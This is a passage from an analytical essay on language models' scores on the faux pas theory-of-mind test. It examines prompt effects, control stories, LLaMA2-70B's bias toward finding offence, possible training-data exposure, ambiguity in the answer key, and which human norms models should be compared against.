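| GPT-4, November 2023 | 46.4% | 46.4% |

Reasoning more than doubled the June GPT-3.5's score, even though the model answered only about four percentage points more of the questions correctly. It got 21 more questions and 30 more whole stories right, which is possible only if its mistakes also became concentrated in fewer stories. The pattern was the same in English, where the score rose from 16.4% to 33.6%.

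If GPT-3.5's mistakes in the answer-only condition had been independent, it would have got about 20% of the Chinese stories right. It got 14%, so its mistakes were spread more evenly across the stories than independent mistakes would be. It may have missed the same question in story after story, and reasoning may have partly corrected this. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't break the scores down by question.

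For GPT-3.5, the prompt mattered more than the model version. Asking the model to reason added 21 points to the June snapshot's score on whole stories, while five months of updates added three. GPT-4 gained nothing from reasoning, so a prompt that helps one model may not help its successor.

### Scores for later models

There is much less faux pas data on newer models than there is from 2023. Holl-Etten and colleagues (2026) mention GPT-5 but write that its progress on theory of mind still needs systematic evaluation.

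*UniToMBench* (2025) reports scores from 32.9% to 73.8% for five OpenAI models on the faux pas task from *ToMBench*. The highest score is level with GPT-4's English scores from 2023 and below the 80.4% for people. The lowest-scoring model did worse than guessing would, and it scored 2% on another task where guessing would give about 25%. Something other than poor social understanding must have lowered that model's scores, such as replies in the wrong format.

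*UniToMBench* also tested a perspective-taking prompting method called SimToM. The model first picks out the events that one character knows about, then answers from that shortened story (described in Chen, Jiang and colleagues' 2025 survey, *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*). The method helps with false belief stories, but it made the models worse at recognising faux pas.

The result makes sense, because a faux pas depends on a fact that the speaker lacks. If we reduce the story about Jill's curtains to what Lisa knows, we lose the fact that Jill has just bought them, which is the reason not to insult them. The reader has to keep both perspectives in mind. Holl-Etten and colleagues asked GPT to put itself in the characters' shoes but didn't remove anything from the story, so their instruction may not have done any harm. But the result makes perspective-taking a less likely reason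 for their high scores than the request for a single answer.

Results from a different test suggest that models have improved a great deal since 2023. The LessWrong post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports that GPT-4 had the best 2023 score on that test's strictest measure, 12.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 now scores 67.4, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4 Pro all score above 60. People score 87.5. The test covers tracking what people believe and know rather than hurtful remarks, so its scores can't replace faux pas scores, but they make it risky to assume that GPT-4's difficulties in 2023 still apply to 2026 models.

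The format of the question still matters for these newer models. They did better when they chose between concrete options for what a character believes than when they had to list everyone who had a piece of information. People's scores were almost the same across the variants. A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) reported a related problem in GPT-4o, whose predictions of actions and inferences about mental states were inconsistent across two logically equivalent tasks. A single faux pas score for a new model would therefore be as hard to interpret as GPT-4's scores were, unless the researchers also varied the question.

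### An experiment to separate the prompt from the model

One of the two main GPT-4 results comes from an early version given a neutral prompt, and the other from a possibly later version given a directive prompt. An experiment would have to give every prompt to every version to separate the effect of the prompt from that of the version.

Researchers could start with the neutral introduction and add one element at a time: a request for the most likely answer, then a ban on explanations, then an instruction to take the characters' perspective. They would give each prompt to the 2023 snapshots that OpenAI still offers, to LLaMA2 and to a current model. They can no longer test the website as it was in April 2023, but LLaMA2's published versions don't change, so testing those would at least show how much the prompt affects the results when the model stays the same.

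Each story should get a fresh chat, and separate runs should use a single long chat to measure any session effect. With four prompts, four versions, twenty stories (half of them controls) and ten repeats, the experiment would need 3,200 replies, which a script could collect. Markers should record clear, tentative and non-committal answers to the belief question separately.

If scores rise with the directive prompts but change little between versions, the prompt explains most of the disagreement over GPT-4. If later versions do better with every prompt, the model itself improved. The most informative result would be later versions doing better only with the neutral prompt, which would mean the updates mainly made the model more likely to commit to an answer it could already give.

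## Whether a right answer shows understanding

A model can give the right answer without using the story. A program that always answered "yes" to the detection question and "no" to the belief question would get full marks on a test with only faux pas stories.

A reviewer for Nature Human Behaviour raised this problem with Strachan and colleagues, whose main test had no control stories. The reviewer asked GPT-4 the detection question without giving it a story. The reviewer also asked, again without a story, whether it was more likely that "Joe knew that Mike was in the cubicles", and GPT-4 nearly always answered "yes".

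A misprint in the manuscript had cut off the end of that question. The full question asked whether Joe "knew or did not know", so "yes" would not have answered it. But the team accepted the broader objection. A model that simply tended to assume ignorance would answer the belief question perfectly in both its original and its likelihood wording.

### How control stories expose a fixed answer

Suppose a test has ten faux pas stories and ten control stories, and a model answers "yes" to every detection question. It gets all ten faux pas stories right and all ten controls wrong, for a score of 50%. More generally, if a model reports a faux pas in a share *h* of the faux pas stories and a share *f* of the controls, its accuracy over equal numbers of each is:

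(*h* + 1 − *f*) / 2

A model that ignores the story has *h* = *f* on average, so it can expect 50% whichever answer it prefers.

The detection scores from the first study by Shapira and colleagues show how much this matters.

| Model | Faux pas stories right (of 10) | Control stories right (of 10) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| Flan-T5-large | 9 | 0 | 45% |
| T5-11b | 8 | 0 | 40% |
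| ChatGPT | 6 | 10 | 80% |
| GPT-3 | 5 | 10 | 75% |

On the faux pas stories alone, Flan-T5-large looks much better than ChatGPT. With the controls included, it does worse than a coin toss.

The published controls are less effective at detecting a model that always gives the same answer to the belief question. "No" is also the right answer for some of the controls, so a model that always answered "no" would get every faux pas story and some of the controls right.

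Control stories also need a separate score. *Social cognition, psychosocial development and well-being in galactosemia*, a clinical study of a metabolic disorder, used a short French version of the test with five faux pas stories and five control stories. The faux pas stories were worth up to 30 points in total and the controls up to 10. Someone who found a faux pas in every story, but answered everything else correctly, would get all 30 points on the faux pas stories and none on the controls. Their combined score would be 75%, which would hide their failure on every control story.

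Some newer work still doesn't show whether models wrongly detect a faux pas in stories without one. Holl-Etten and colleagues ran the ten control stories but reported only the faux pas scores, and the faux pas task in *CogToM* always contains a faux pas.

### LLaMA2-70B's near-perfect score

Another reviewer had asked the team to add a model that other researchers could download, because OpenAI could change or withdraw its models. The team chose LLaMA2. LLaMA2-70B was the weakest of the three main models overall, but the only one to beat people on the faux pas test.

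| Test | LLaMA2-70B's typical difference from people |
|---|---|
| Irony | −0.42 |
| Hinting | −0.20 |
| Strange stories | −0.13 |
| Faux pas | +0.10 |

The irony test included sincere remarks as controls. LLaMA2-70B made mistakes on both ironic and sincere remarks and was poor at telling them apart. The faux pas test had no equivalent check.

The result for the smallest LLaMA2 model, with 7 billion parameters, makes LLaMA2-70B's high score look even odder. The smaller model scored 0.53 below LLaMA2-70B on hints but only about 0.25 below it on faux pas, which puts it at roughly 75% on the faux pas stories, well above GPT-4. Its scores are less reliable, however, because many of its replies were unusable and the team had to regenerate them. Either the LLaMA2 models were unusually good at faux pas or their high scores came from something other than skill at recognizing them.

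### One story, three endings

To find out, Strachan and colleagues wrote six new stories with three possible endings each. In one story, Michael was an awkward boy at school who spent his time alone writing poetry. He has since become confident and sociable. At a reunion ten years later, he meets Amanda, who was in his English class, and she makes one of three remarks.

| Ending | Amanda's remark | What it suggests |
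|---|---|---|
| Faux pas | She describes a "super awkward" boy from English who wrote poetry, and hopes he isn't there | She hasn't recognised Michael |
| Neutral | "Do you know where the bar is?" | Nothing either way |
| Knowledge implied | "Do you still write poetry?" | She has recognised him |

The belief question is whether Amanda more likely knew or didn't know that Michael was the boy from her class. The three versions are identical up to the remark, so a model with a fixed preference for one answer would give that answer to all three.

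The team collected the answers in October and November 2023. Each of the 900 human participants read only one version of one story, which gave about 50 people per version. Each model answered every version 15 times, always in a new chat so that it couldn't compare the endings or copy an earlier answer. That made 90 answers per model for each type of ending.

The team sorted the answers into "knew", "didn't know" and "unsure", then compared each of the other two endings with the neutral one.

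| | More "didn't know" for faux pas than neutral? | More "knew" for knowledge implied than neutral? | "Unsure": faux pas, neutral, knowledge implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Yes | Yes | 4%, 9%, 0% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | Yes | 7%, 47%, 19% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | Yes | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| LLaMA2-70B | Yes | No clear difference | 0%, 0%, 0% |

People and both GPT models gave more "didn't know" answers when the remark implied ignorance and fewer when it implied knowledge. LLaMA2-70B also gave more "didn't know" answers when the remark implied ignorance, but it did not clearly distinguish "Do you still write poetry?", which implies knowledge, from a question about the bar.

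In their abstract, Strachan and colleagues call LLaMA2-70B's superiority "illusory" and suggest a bias towards attributing ignorance. This goes slightly further than their data. LLaMA2-70B responded differently to the faux pas endings, which a model that always gave the same answer would not have done. The evidence that it responded the same way to the other two endings is also weak. The Bayes factor was 0.56, so the answers were only about 1.8 times as likely if there was no real difference as if there was one. In the discussion, they write more cautiously that the perfect performance "may be illusory".

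### Finding offence everywhere

The detection question gives much stronger evidence against LLaMA2-70B. The table shows how often people and models answered that someone had said something they shouldn't have. The last column applies the formula above to the faux pas and neutral endings.

| | Faux pas | Neutral | Knowledge implied | Accuracy, faux pas and neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 19% | 30% | 82% |
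| GPT-4 | 100% | 15% | 28% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 71% | 88% | 64% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

On the faux pas endings alone, all three models get full marks and people score lowest. But LLaMA2-70B reported something offensive in every version of every story, including the one in which Amanda asks where the bar is, so its detection answers contained no information about the stories.

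GPT-3.5 had a milder form of the same bias. GPT-4 did not, and its rates for the neutral and knowledge-implied endings were close to people's. It called the faux pas remarks wrong more often than people did, which fits the earlier finding that some participants don't like to blame a speaker who didn't know.

Some "yes" answers to the other two endings are reasonable. In one story, Emma works in a café and turns off the radio just as a song by her customer Gareth comes on. She does this in all three versions, and a reader could reasonably find it rude whatever she says next. Reminding Michael of his poetry could also embarrass him. This may be why 30% of people objected to the remarks that implied knowledge.

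The wording may also have biased the models towards reporting an offence. All four questions came with each story, and the identification question presupposes an offence, so a model that tends to give every question an answer would be more likely to say "yes" to the first one. GPT-4 and most people did not show this bias, but it could explain part of LLaMA2-70B's 100% score.

*Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) finds a similar difference between open and closed models when comparing their judgments of social norm violations with people's. All the open models overestimate how wrong a situation is, while most of the closed models are close to human ratings. The situations are not faux pas stories, but the result suggests that a high detection score from an open model still needs a control.

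### What the three endings show about GPT-4

GPT-4's perfect score on the likelihood version did not come from a general preference for "didn't know". If anything, it leaned the other way when the story gave no clue. The published test statistics imply that at least two-thirds of its definite answers to the neutral endings were "knew". When the remark implied knowledge, its "unsure" answers fell by 25 and its "knew" answers rose by about the same number. (These are calculations from the chi-square values, since the article's text gives only the "unsure" counts.)

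GPT-4 answered "unsure" 47% of the time when the ending was neutral, meaning the remark didn't reveal whether the speaker knew. That fell to 19% when the remark implied that the speaker knew and 7% when it implied that the speaker didn't. People were unsure about only 9% of the neutral endings. These results fit the idea that GPT-4 could make the inference but needed stronger evidence than people do before it would commit to an answer.

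However, the experiment used only the likelihood question, so it can't show how GPT-4 would have answered "Did Amanda know?", the wording that produced its poor score. It also used only six stories, so a few unusual ones could have had a large effect.

A more serious problem is that the remarks differ in tone as well as in what they imply about the speaker. All six faux pas endings contain an insult or a complaint: the boy was awkward, the car is ugly, the food was terrible, and so on. None of the remarks that imply knowledge is a direct insult, and several are warm, such as "I love this song." The neutral remarks are mostly about something else. A model could follow three crude rules and produce GPT-4's pattern:

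- If the speaker is rude about something, answer "didn't know".
- If the speaker mentions it in a friendly or neutral way, answer "knew".
- If the speaker changes the subject, answer "unsure".

These rules would work because people don't usually insult their friends on purpose. A human reader may rely on this too, but can also recognise exceptions. None of the 18 versions includes a deliberate insult, in which the speaker knows the key fact and is rude anyway, or a kind remark from someone who clearly doesn't know it. Without those two cases, we can't tell whether GPT-4 worked out what Amanda knew or reacted to how she sounded.

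In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about false belief tests. They write that control trials can exclude simple heuristics, but that researchers should also test other explanations, such as associative learning. They draw a comparison with animal research, where scientists have gradually ruled out simpler explanations through many different experiments. They also warn against assuming that the simpler explanation must be right. The three-ending experiment fits this approach well because it rules out a fixed answer for GPT-4 and leaves other shortcuts for later experiments to test.

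### Stories the models may have seen before

A model could also pass because the test was in its training data. The reviewer who had objected to the lack of controls gave the example of multiplying 241 by 3,728. A child who answers 898,448 has probably never seen the question before and must know how to multiply, but a machine whose training data contained 10,000 copies of the answer might be unable to multiply. The reviewer called passing published tests "the lowest bar to clear" for language models.

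Exposure to the published answers would explain high scores better than low ones. GPT-4 scored about 50% in April 2023, and it would have scored higher if it had been repeating the answers in the published manuals. The concern therefore applies mainly to LLaMA2-70B's near-perfect score, GPT-4's perfect score on the likelihood version, and the 92% that Holl-Etten and colleagues found.

Strachan and colleagues tried to check whether models had already seen the published stories by also testing them on five new ones. A model that had memorised the published stories should do worse on the new ones. People found the new stories slightly easier, while GPT-4 and LLaMA2-70B showed no significant difference. But the Bayes factors were 0.77 for GPT-4 and 0.43 for LLaMA2-70B, so the data only slightly favour "no difference".

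Even a clear result would not have settled the question. The team warns that novel items are "of limited strength" for the faux pas test because the stories have such a regular structure. One character has a reason to care about something, another makes an unfortunate remark about it, and the answers are always "yes" and "no". A model that had learned this pattern from the published stories could apply it to Jill's curtains or to any new story built the same way. New items are a better check for the hinting test and the strange stories, where each item needs a different explanation.

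Holl-Etten and colleagues agree that the novel items were too similar to the old ones in form and language. They recommend using an entirely new kind of item and a different language. On the faux pas test they changed only the language, and GPT-4 did as well in German as in English. This makes it less likely that GPT-4 was reproducing English text word for word.

It does not rule out exposure, however. The German translation dates from 2004 and is also online. A model trained on several languages could apply what it learned from English discussions of the story about Jill's curtains to the German version. Holl-Etten and colleagues accept that they can't rule out overlap with the training data.

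A secret set of stories would be a stronger check. In *Clever Hans*, Shapira and colleagues had access to a secret set of questions for SocialIQa, their test about motives and reactions. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 samples of 100 questions from each of the public and secret sets, and neither model's scores differed significantly between the two. They called this inconclusive because a model could still have learned from similar examples without seeing the exact questions. They also note that nobody outside OpenAI can directly measure how much the questions overlap with the training data, which the company has not published.

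The three-ending stories are the best available check on whether GPT-4's answers reflect earlier exposure to faux pas tests, although the team wrote them for another purpose. All six stories were new, and the right answer to the belief question depended on the ending, so GPT-4 could not have produced its pattern of answers by memorising the published stories and their answers.

### Changing the story so that the answer changes

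Researchers can also test for learned patterns by changing one detail of a familiar story so that the usual answer becomes wrong. Most of this work has used false belief stories, such as one in which someone moves a toy from a box to a cupboard while another character is away. If the containers are transparent, the returning character should see at once where the toy is.

Shapira and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly for standard stories of this kind. It scored 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object was on top of them instead of inside. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) identifies the same pattern in several studies, with models succeeding on standard examples and failing after minimal alterations.

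These failures are hard to interpret. Strachan and colleagues gave altered false belief stories to 757 people, who also did badly on the two changes that had reduced GPT-4's score to zero. The people did well when someone told the character about the move in advance, but both GPT models failed. Shapira and colleagues had found that GPT-4 got 83% on their version of that change, so altered stories can produce conflicting scores too.

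The human results did not satisfy the reviewer. The models still seemed much worse than people, the reviewer argued, and a machine that fails new multiplication problems isn't good at multiplication just because people sometimes fail them too. The team replied that the changes involve physical facts, such as what someone can see through glass, so a failure might have little to do with beliefs. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar explanation, that many such errors come from a model's limited knowledge of the physical world. The reviewer answered that the standard stories need physical knowledge too, since a reader has to realise that someone outside a room can't see into it.

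Altered faux pas stories would largely avoid this dispute, because a researcher can change what a character knows without changing anything physical. In one version, Jill phones Lisa before the visit to say how much she loves the curtains she has just chosen, and Lisa still calls them horrible when she arrives. The answer to the belief question is now "yes", and the remark is a deliberate insult or at least very blunt. In another version, Jill tells Lisa beforehand that the curtains came with the house and that she can't wait to get rid of them. Lisa's remark is now harmless, so the answer to the detection question becomes "no".

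A model that has learned the usual pattern of answers can still pass novel items, because only the wording changes. These versions would change the answers while keeping most of the wording, so a model that had memorised Jill's story, or that assumed every rude remark was an accident, would get them wrong.

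## Whether "it is unclear" is a wrong answer, and which humans set the standard

Every score so far depends on an answer key, and one reviewer for Nature Human Behaviour thought part of the key was wrong. The manuscript's example was the apple pie story, in which a guest called Uncle Tom makes a tactless remark. The expected answer is that he didn't know what kind of pie it was, but the reviewer's intuition matched GPT-4's answer that the story leaves this unclear.

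The reviewer suggested that Uncle Tom may have assumed his hosts knew he disliked that kind of pie, when in fact they had forgotten. The same thing had happened to someone close to the reviewer with a banana cake, and the baker was offended but also recognised having made a mistake. On this reading, Uncle Tom could know what was in the pie and still cause offence by accident, so the belief question would not separate an accident from a deliberate insult. The reviewer found it "highly questionable" to penalise a non-committal answer.

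### How far people agree with the answer key

Strachan and colleagues replied that intuitions vary, especially when a story resembles something in the reader's own life, so researchers need answers from many people. They checked their data and found that 40 of 51 participants (78.4%) had given the expected answer about the pie, the second-lowest figure for any story. For the story about Jill's curtains, 47 participants (92.2%) had done so, and the researchers made that story their example instead.

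This reply counts an answer as correct because most people give it, even though the story doesn't state it. The published article acknowledges this by calling the GPT models' answers incorrect "at least when compared against human responses". Shapira and colleagues are similarly careful about the story in which Richard insults the toy aeroplane James gave him. They write that, if we assume good intentions, it is "a reasonable possible interpretation" that Richard had forgotten or didn't know.

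There is a good case for this standard. Someone who asks whether Lisa knew about the curtains usually wants to know what probably happened, so "the story doesn't say" is unhelpful. Strachan and colleagues also argue that part of the purpose of theory of mind is to help people settle on a likely explanation, because they have to act on their guesses about each other, whereas a chatbot doesn't have to act on its guess about Lisa.

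But people also commit to an answer when they have little to go on, as they did with the neutral endings in the three-ending experiment, though they were asked which answer was more likely, which encourages a choice. Psychologists also treat reasoning about ambiguous situations as part of theory of mind and have separate tests for it, so a reader who notices that a story leaves something open may be showing social skill too.

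People disagreed about the pie, but they almost never gave non-committal answers, so most of the 11 who missed the question presumably said that Uncle Tom did know. People averaged about 90% on the published stories, which suggests that up to a tenth of their answers were definite mistakes of this kind. The two GPT models made hardly any, so both would beat people if markers penalised only definite mistakes. A program that always answered "it is unclear" would also beat people under that rule, which is a good reason not to adopt it. Still, GPT-4 is "below human" on this test only if markers penalise a non-committal answer as much as a wrong one.

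If GPT-4 was responding to real ambiguity, it should have hedged most on the stories that divided people. Strachan and colleagues compared scores story by story and found no systematic tendency for people and models to fail on the same stories. GPT-4 also hedged about Jill's curtains, on which people mostly agreed. This suggests that the hedging came more from GPT-4's caution than from the stories. The evidence is limited, because human scores varied little between stories and 51 people give only a rough estimate of agreement. The exact 95% confidence intervals for agreement are about 65% to 89% for the pie story and about 81% to 98% for the curtains story.

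"It is unclear" is therefore a defensible answer about Uncle Tom and a weaker one about Lisa, but a single scoring rule for all the stories counts both as the same mistake.

### Two badly worded questions

The first is the detection question, which a sizeable minority of the online adults took to be about blame. One answered, "no he didn't say anything wrong because he didn't know". Under all-questions scoring, that person fails the story even though the answer contains the inference the test is meant to measure. Many of these participants still identified the remark when answering the next question. One wrote that nothing was "wrong", but that the answer was probably the comment about not liking apple.

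The adult version of the test reduces the problem by adding "or something awkward" to the question, because a reader can find a remark awkward without blaming the speaker.

The other faulty question, about Alice and Emma's story competition, has two defensible answers because Alice's last words, "Oh nothing", suggest that she has just realised Emma hadn't heard the results. Both people and models sometimes answered "yes" on that basis.

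That fault is easy to fix, because the question could specify the moment when Alice said she was sorry. Rewording wouldn't settle what Uncle Tom knew, because the story doesn't make it clear. Until someone fixes the competition question, a reader who understood everything can lose a tenth of the marks on a ten-story test if the study accepts only "no".

### Which people count as "human level"

The human scores behind "below human" and "near human" come from very different groups. Shapira and colleagues used the schoolchildren from the 1999 study.

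Strachan and colleagues recruited adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The adults were native English speakers aged 18 to 70, with no history of psychiatric conditions or dyslexia, and the team collected no other demographic details. Across the whole project, the team excluded 13 people who seemed to have used a language model or hadn't answered the questions.

The 95% figure that Holl-Etten and colleagues borrowed comes from 59 neurotypical adults. Atherton and Cross had tested them as part of research on autistic traits, in which more than 650 adults took either the standard test or a version with animal characters.

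A dementia study used scoring closer to that of Holl-Etten and colleagues. In *Social cognition impairment in genetic frontotemporal dementia within the GENFI cohort*, Russell, Greaves and colleagues (2020) gave 245 healthy adults a short cartoon version with five faux pas stories worth six points each, as in the GPT study, and five control stories worth 10 points in total. The adults averaged 35.1 out of 40, or 88%.

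The table compares these human scores with the two English scores from Holl-Etten and colleagues.

| Human group | What the human score counts | Human score | GPT-3.5 (84%) | GPT-4 (92%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotypical adults, Atherton and Cross | Detection question | 95% | Below | Slightly below |
| Adults with many autistic traits, Atherton and Cross | Detection question | 89% | Below | Slightly above |
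| Online adults, Strachan and colleagues | Belief question | About 90% | Below | About level |
| Healthy adults, Russell and colleagues | Points, including control stories | 88% | Slightly below | Slightly above |
| Children aged 9–11, 1999 study | All questions right | 82% | Slightly above | Above |

None of these comparisons is fair, because the rules and most of the stories differ, but they show how easily a verdict can change. Depending on the comparison, GPT-3.5 does worse than adults or slightly better than schoolchildren, and GPT-4 can score above or below the human average.

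GPT-3.5 could compare even better with the healthy adults in Russell and colleagues' study. If those adults lost all their missing points on the faux pas stories, they averaged 25.1 out of 30 on those stories, or 84%, the same as GPT-3.5. Their scores also varied widely. The standard deviation was 4.6 points, so a healthy adult one standard deviation below the mean scored about 76% on the whole test.

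GPT-4's score of about 50% in April 2023 is below every human figure in the table, so it would be below human level with any of those comparison groups. That result depends on the answer key, while the near-human result in November depends much more on which humans GPT-4 is compared with.

### What the test measures in people

A low score can be a sign of serious illness. In the study by Russell and colleagues, people with symptoms of inherited frontotemporal dementia averaged between 18.7 and 29.2 out of 40, depending on which gene was affected. Language problems, as well as damage to social understanding, could have lowered these scores. In the lowest-scoring genetic group, half of those with symptoms had primary progressive aphasia, which mainly affects language.

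*Mini-SEA*, a study of French speakers in Quebec, also found significant differences between healthy people and people with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. Its battery combined a faux pas test with an emotion recognition test.

The evidence is less consistent for autistic adults. *Investigating visual perspective taking and belief reasoning in autistic adults* (2024) notes that some studies using advanced tasks of this kind found lower scores in this group, but many others found no difference. A normal score therefore can't rule out social difficulties.

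A total score also does not identify a single ability. Stone and colleagues (2003) point out that the faux pas task measures more than one type of mental state attribution. One person may lose points on questions about what the speaker knew, and another on questions about how the listener felt.

The test is fairly reliable in people. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability with a maximum of 1, is higher when people who do well on some stories also do well on the rest. *Empathy through the Pandemic* cites earlier reliability estimates of 0.91 for the 20-story test and 0.83 for repeating it over three months. *Same or different?* reports an alpha of 0.83 for the faux pas stories and 0.70 for the controls in a sample of 760 children. Among the 243 children without disabilities, the figures were 0.75 and 0.67. One likely reason is that these children's scores are closer together, which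 makes it harder to rank them consistently.

Adult scores have a similar problem at the top of the scale. If most healthy adults get nearly everything right, a test designed for patients can detect a marked impairment but can't distinguish ordinary social skill from exceptional skill. This limits what we can conclude when a model reaches the human average.

### The same story in twelve countries

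Even healthy adults disagree about what counts as a faux pas. Quesque, Coutrot and colleagues (2022), in *Does Culture Shape Our Understanding of Others’ Thoughts and Emotions?*, tested 587 people in 12 countries. Age, gender and education all affected the scores, but after the researchers controlled for them, differences between countries still accounted for more than 20% of the variation. They also separated the effect of nationality from problems with translation.

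The English participants did best on the faux pas test, which came from the UK. *Questioning the Universal Application of Neurocognitive Tests*, a press release from Inserm, the French institute that led the study, gives two examples. All the English participants thought it was a faux pas to mistake a restaurant customer for a waiter, but only 65% of the Canadians did. All the English participants thought it was normal to give up a bus seat for an elderly person, but 21% of the Chinese participants thought it was a faux pas.

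The third of healthy Canadians who saw no faux pas can surely work out what a confused diner believes. They may understand the mistake but not think it breaks a social rule. The detection question can't distinguish this from a failure to understand the diner's belief, and the belief question can do so only if researchers score it separately.

To account for differences between populations, clinicians collect local norms. The Mini-SEA, for example, has norms for French-speaking Quebecers aged 50 and over. A language model has no age, schooling or home country, so it isn't obvious whose norms should apply. Holl-Etten and colleagues compared GPT's English and German scores with the same human figure. A model trained mostly on English text could do well on an English test partly because it has learned the manners of English speakers.

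### Does a human test stay valid for a model?

Strachan and colleagues defended their use of established tests by arguing that psychologists have validated them in people and shown them to be reliable. They thought this especially important because some claims about theory of mind in language models rested on a single test or even a single story. To preserve that validity, they ran each test in one session instead of opening a new chat for every story.

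The reviewer who had raised the problem of memorised answers thought this missed the point. Researchers have to establish the test's validity again when they give it to a different kind of test-taker.

Reliability doesn't transfer automatically either. Cronbach's alpha describes differences between people, whereas repeated sessions with GPT-4 show only how consistent one system is.

Models can also combine abilities and failures in ways that would be surprising in a person. Examples are GPT-3.5's contrasting scores on the adult faux pas test and the Social Stories Questionnaire, and LLaMA2-70B's tendency to find offence everywhere. A clinician can reasonably guess a patient's related abilities from a faux pas score, but these results give little reason to do the same for a model.

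Shapira and colleagues compare models with typically developing children but add that "we do not diagnose models". A faux pas score can show how often a model's answers match those of a particular group of people, whether or not it reaches them in the same way. To treat the score as a measure of theory of mind, researchers would also need to show that it predicts how the model handles other social situations.

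### Giving people and models the same test

Researchers have already collected matching human data for other theory of mind tests. Jones, Trott and Bergen (2024), in *Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory*, measured human performance on each of their six experiments. Siy, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, wrote a new test and gathered an adult benchmark for it.

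Strachan and colleagues came closest to this on faux pas. They used the same stories, questions and scoring for people and models, and published results for each story in their supplement, but they didn't specify how to treat uncertainty. A follow-up could give people and models the same two sets of instructions, one asking only what the story establishes and the other asking what most likely happened. Both would offer "yes", "no" and "can't tell" as answers to the belief question.

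The researchers should then publish the percentage of people who gave each answer to each story, separately for each country and age group. About 250 people per story, in each group and with each set of instructions, would be enough to estimate 80% agreement to within five percentage points.

If people also chose "can't tell" when asked what the story establishes, GPT-4's answers in 2023 would look like a reasonable reading of a vague question. If nearly everyone still answered "no", the objection to the answer key would be much weaker. Stories that still divided people, as Uncle Tom's pie may well do, shouldn't have a single correct answer. A model's answers to those stories could instead be compared with the distribution of human answers.
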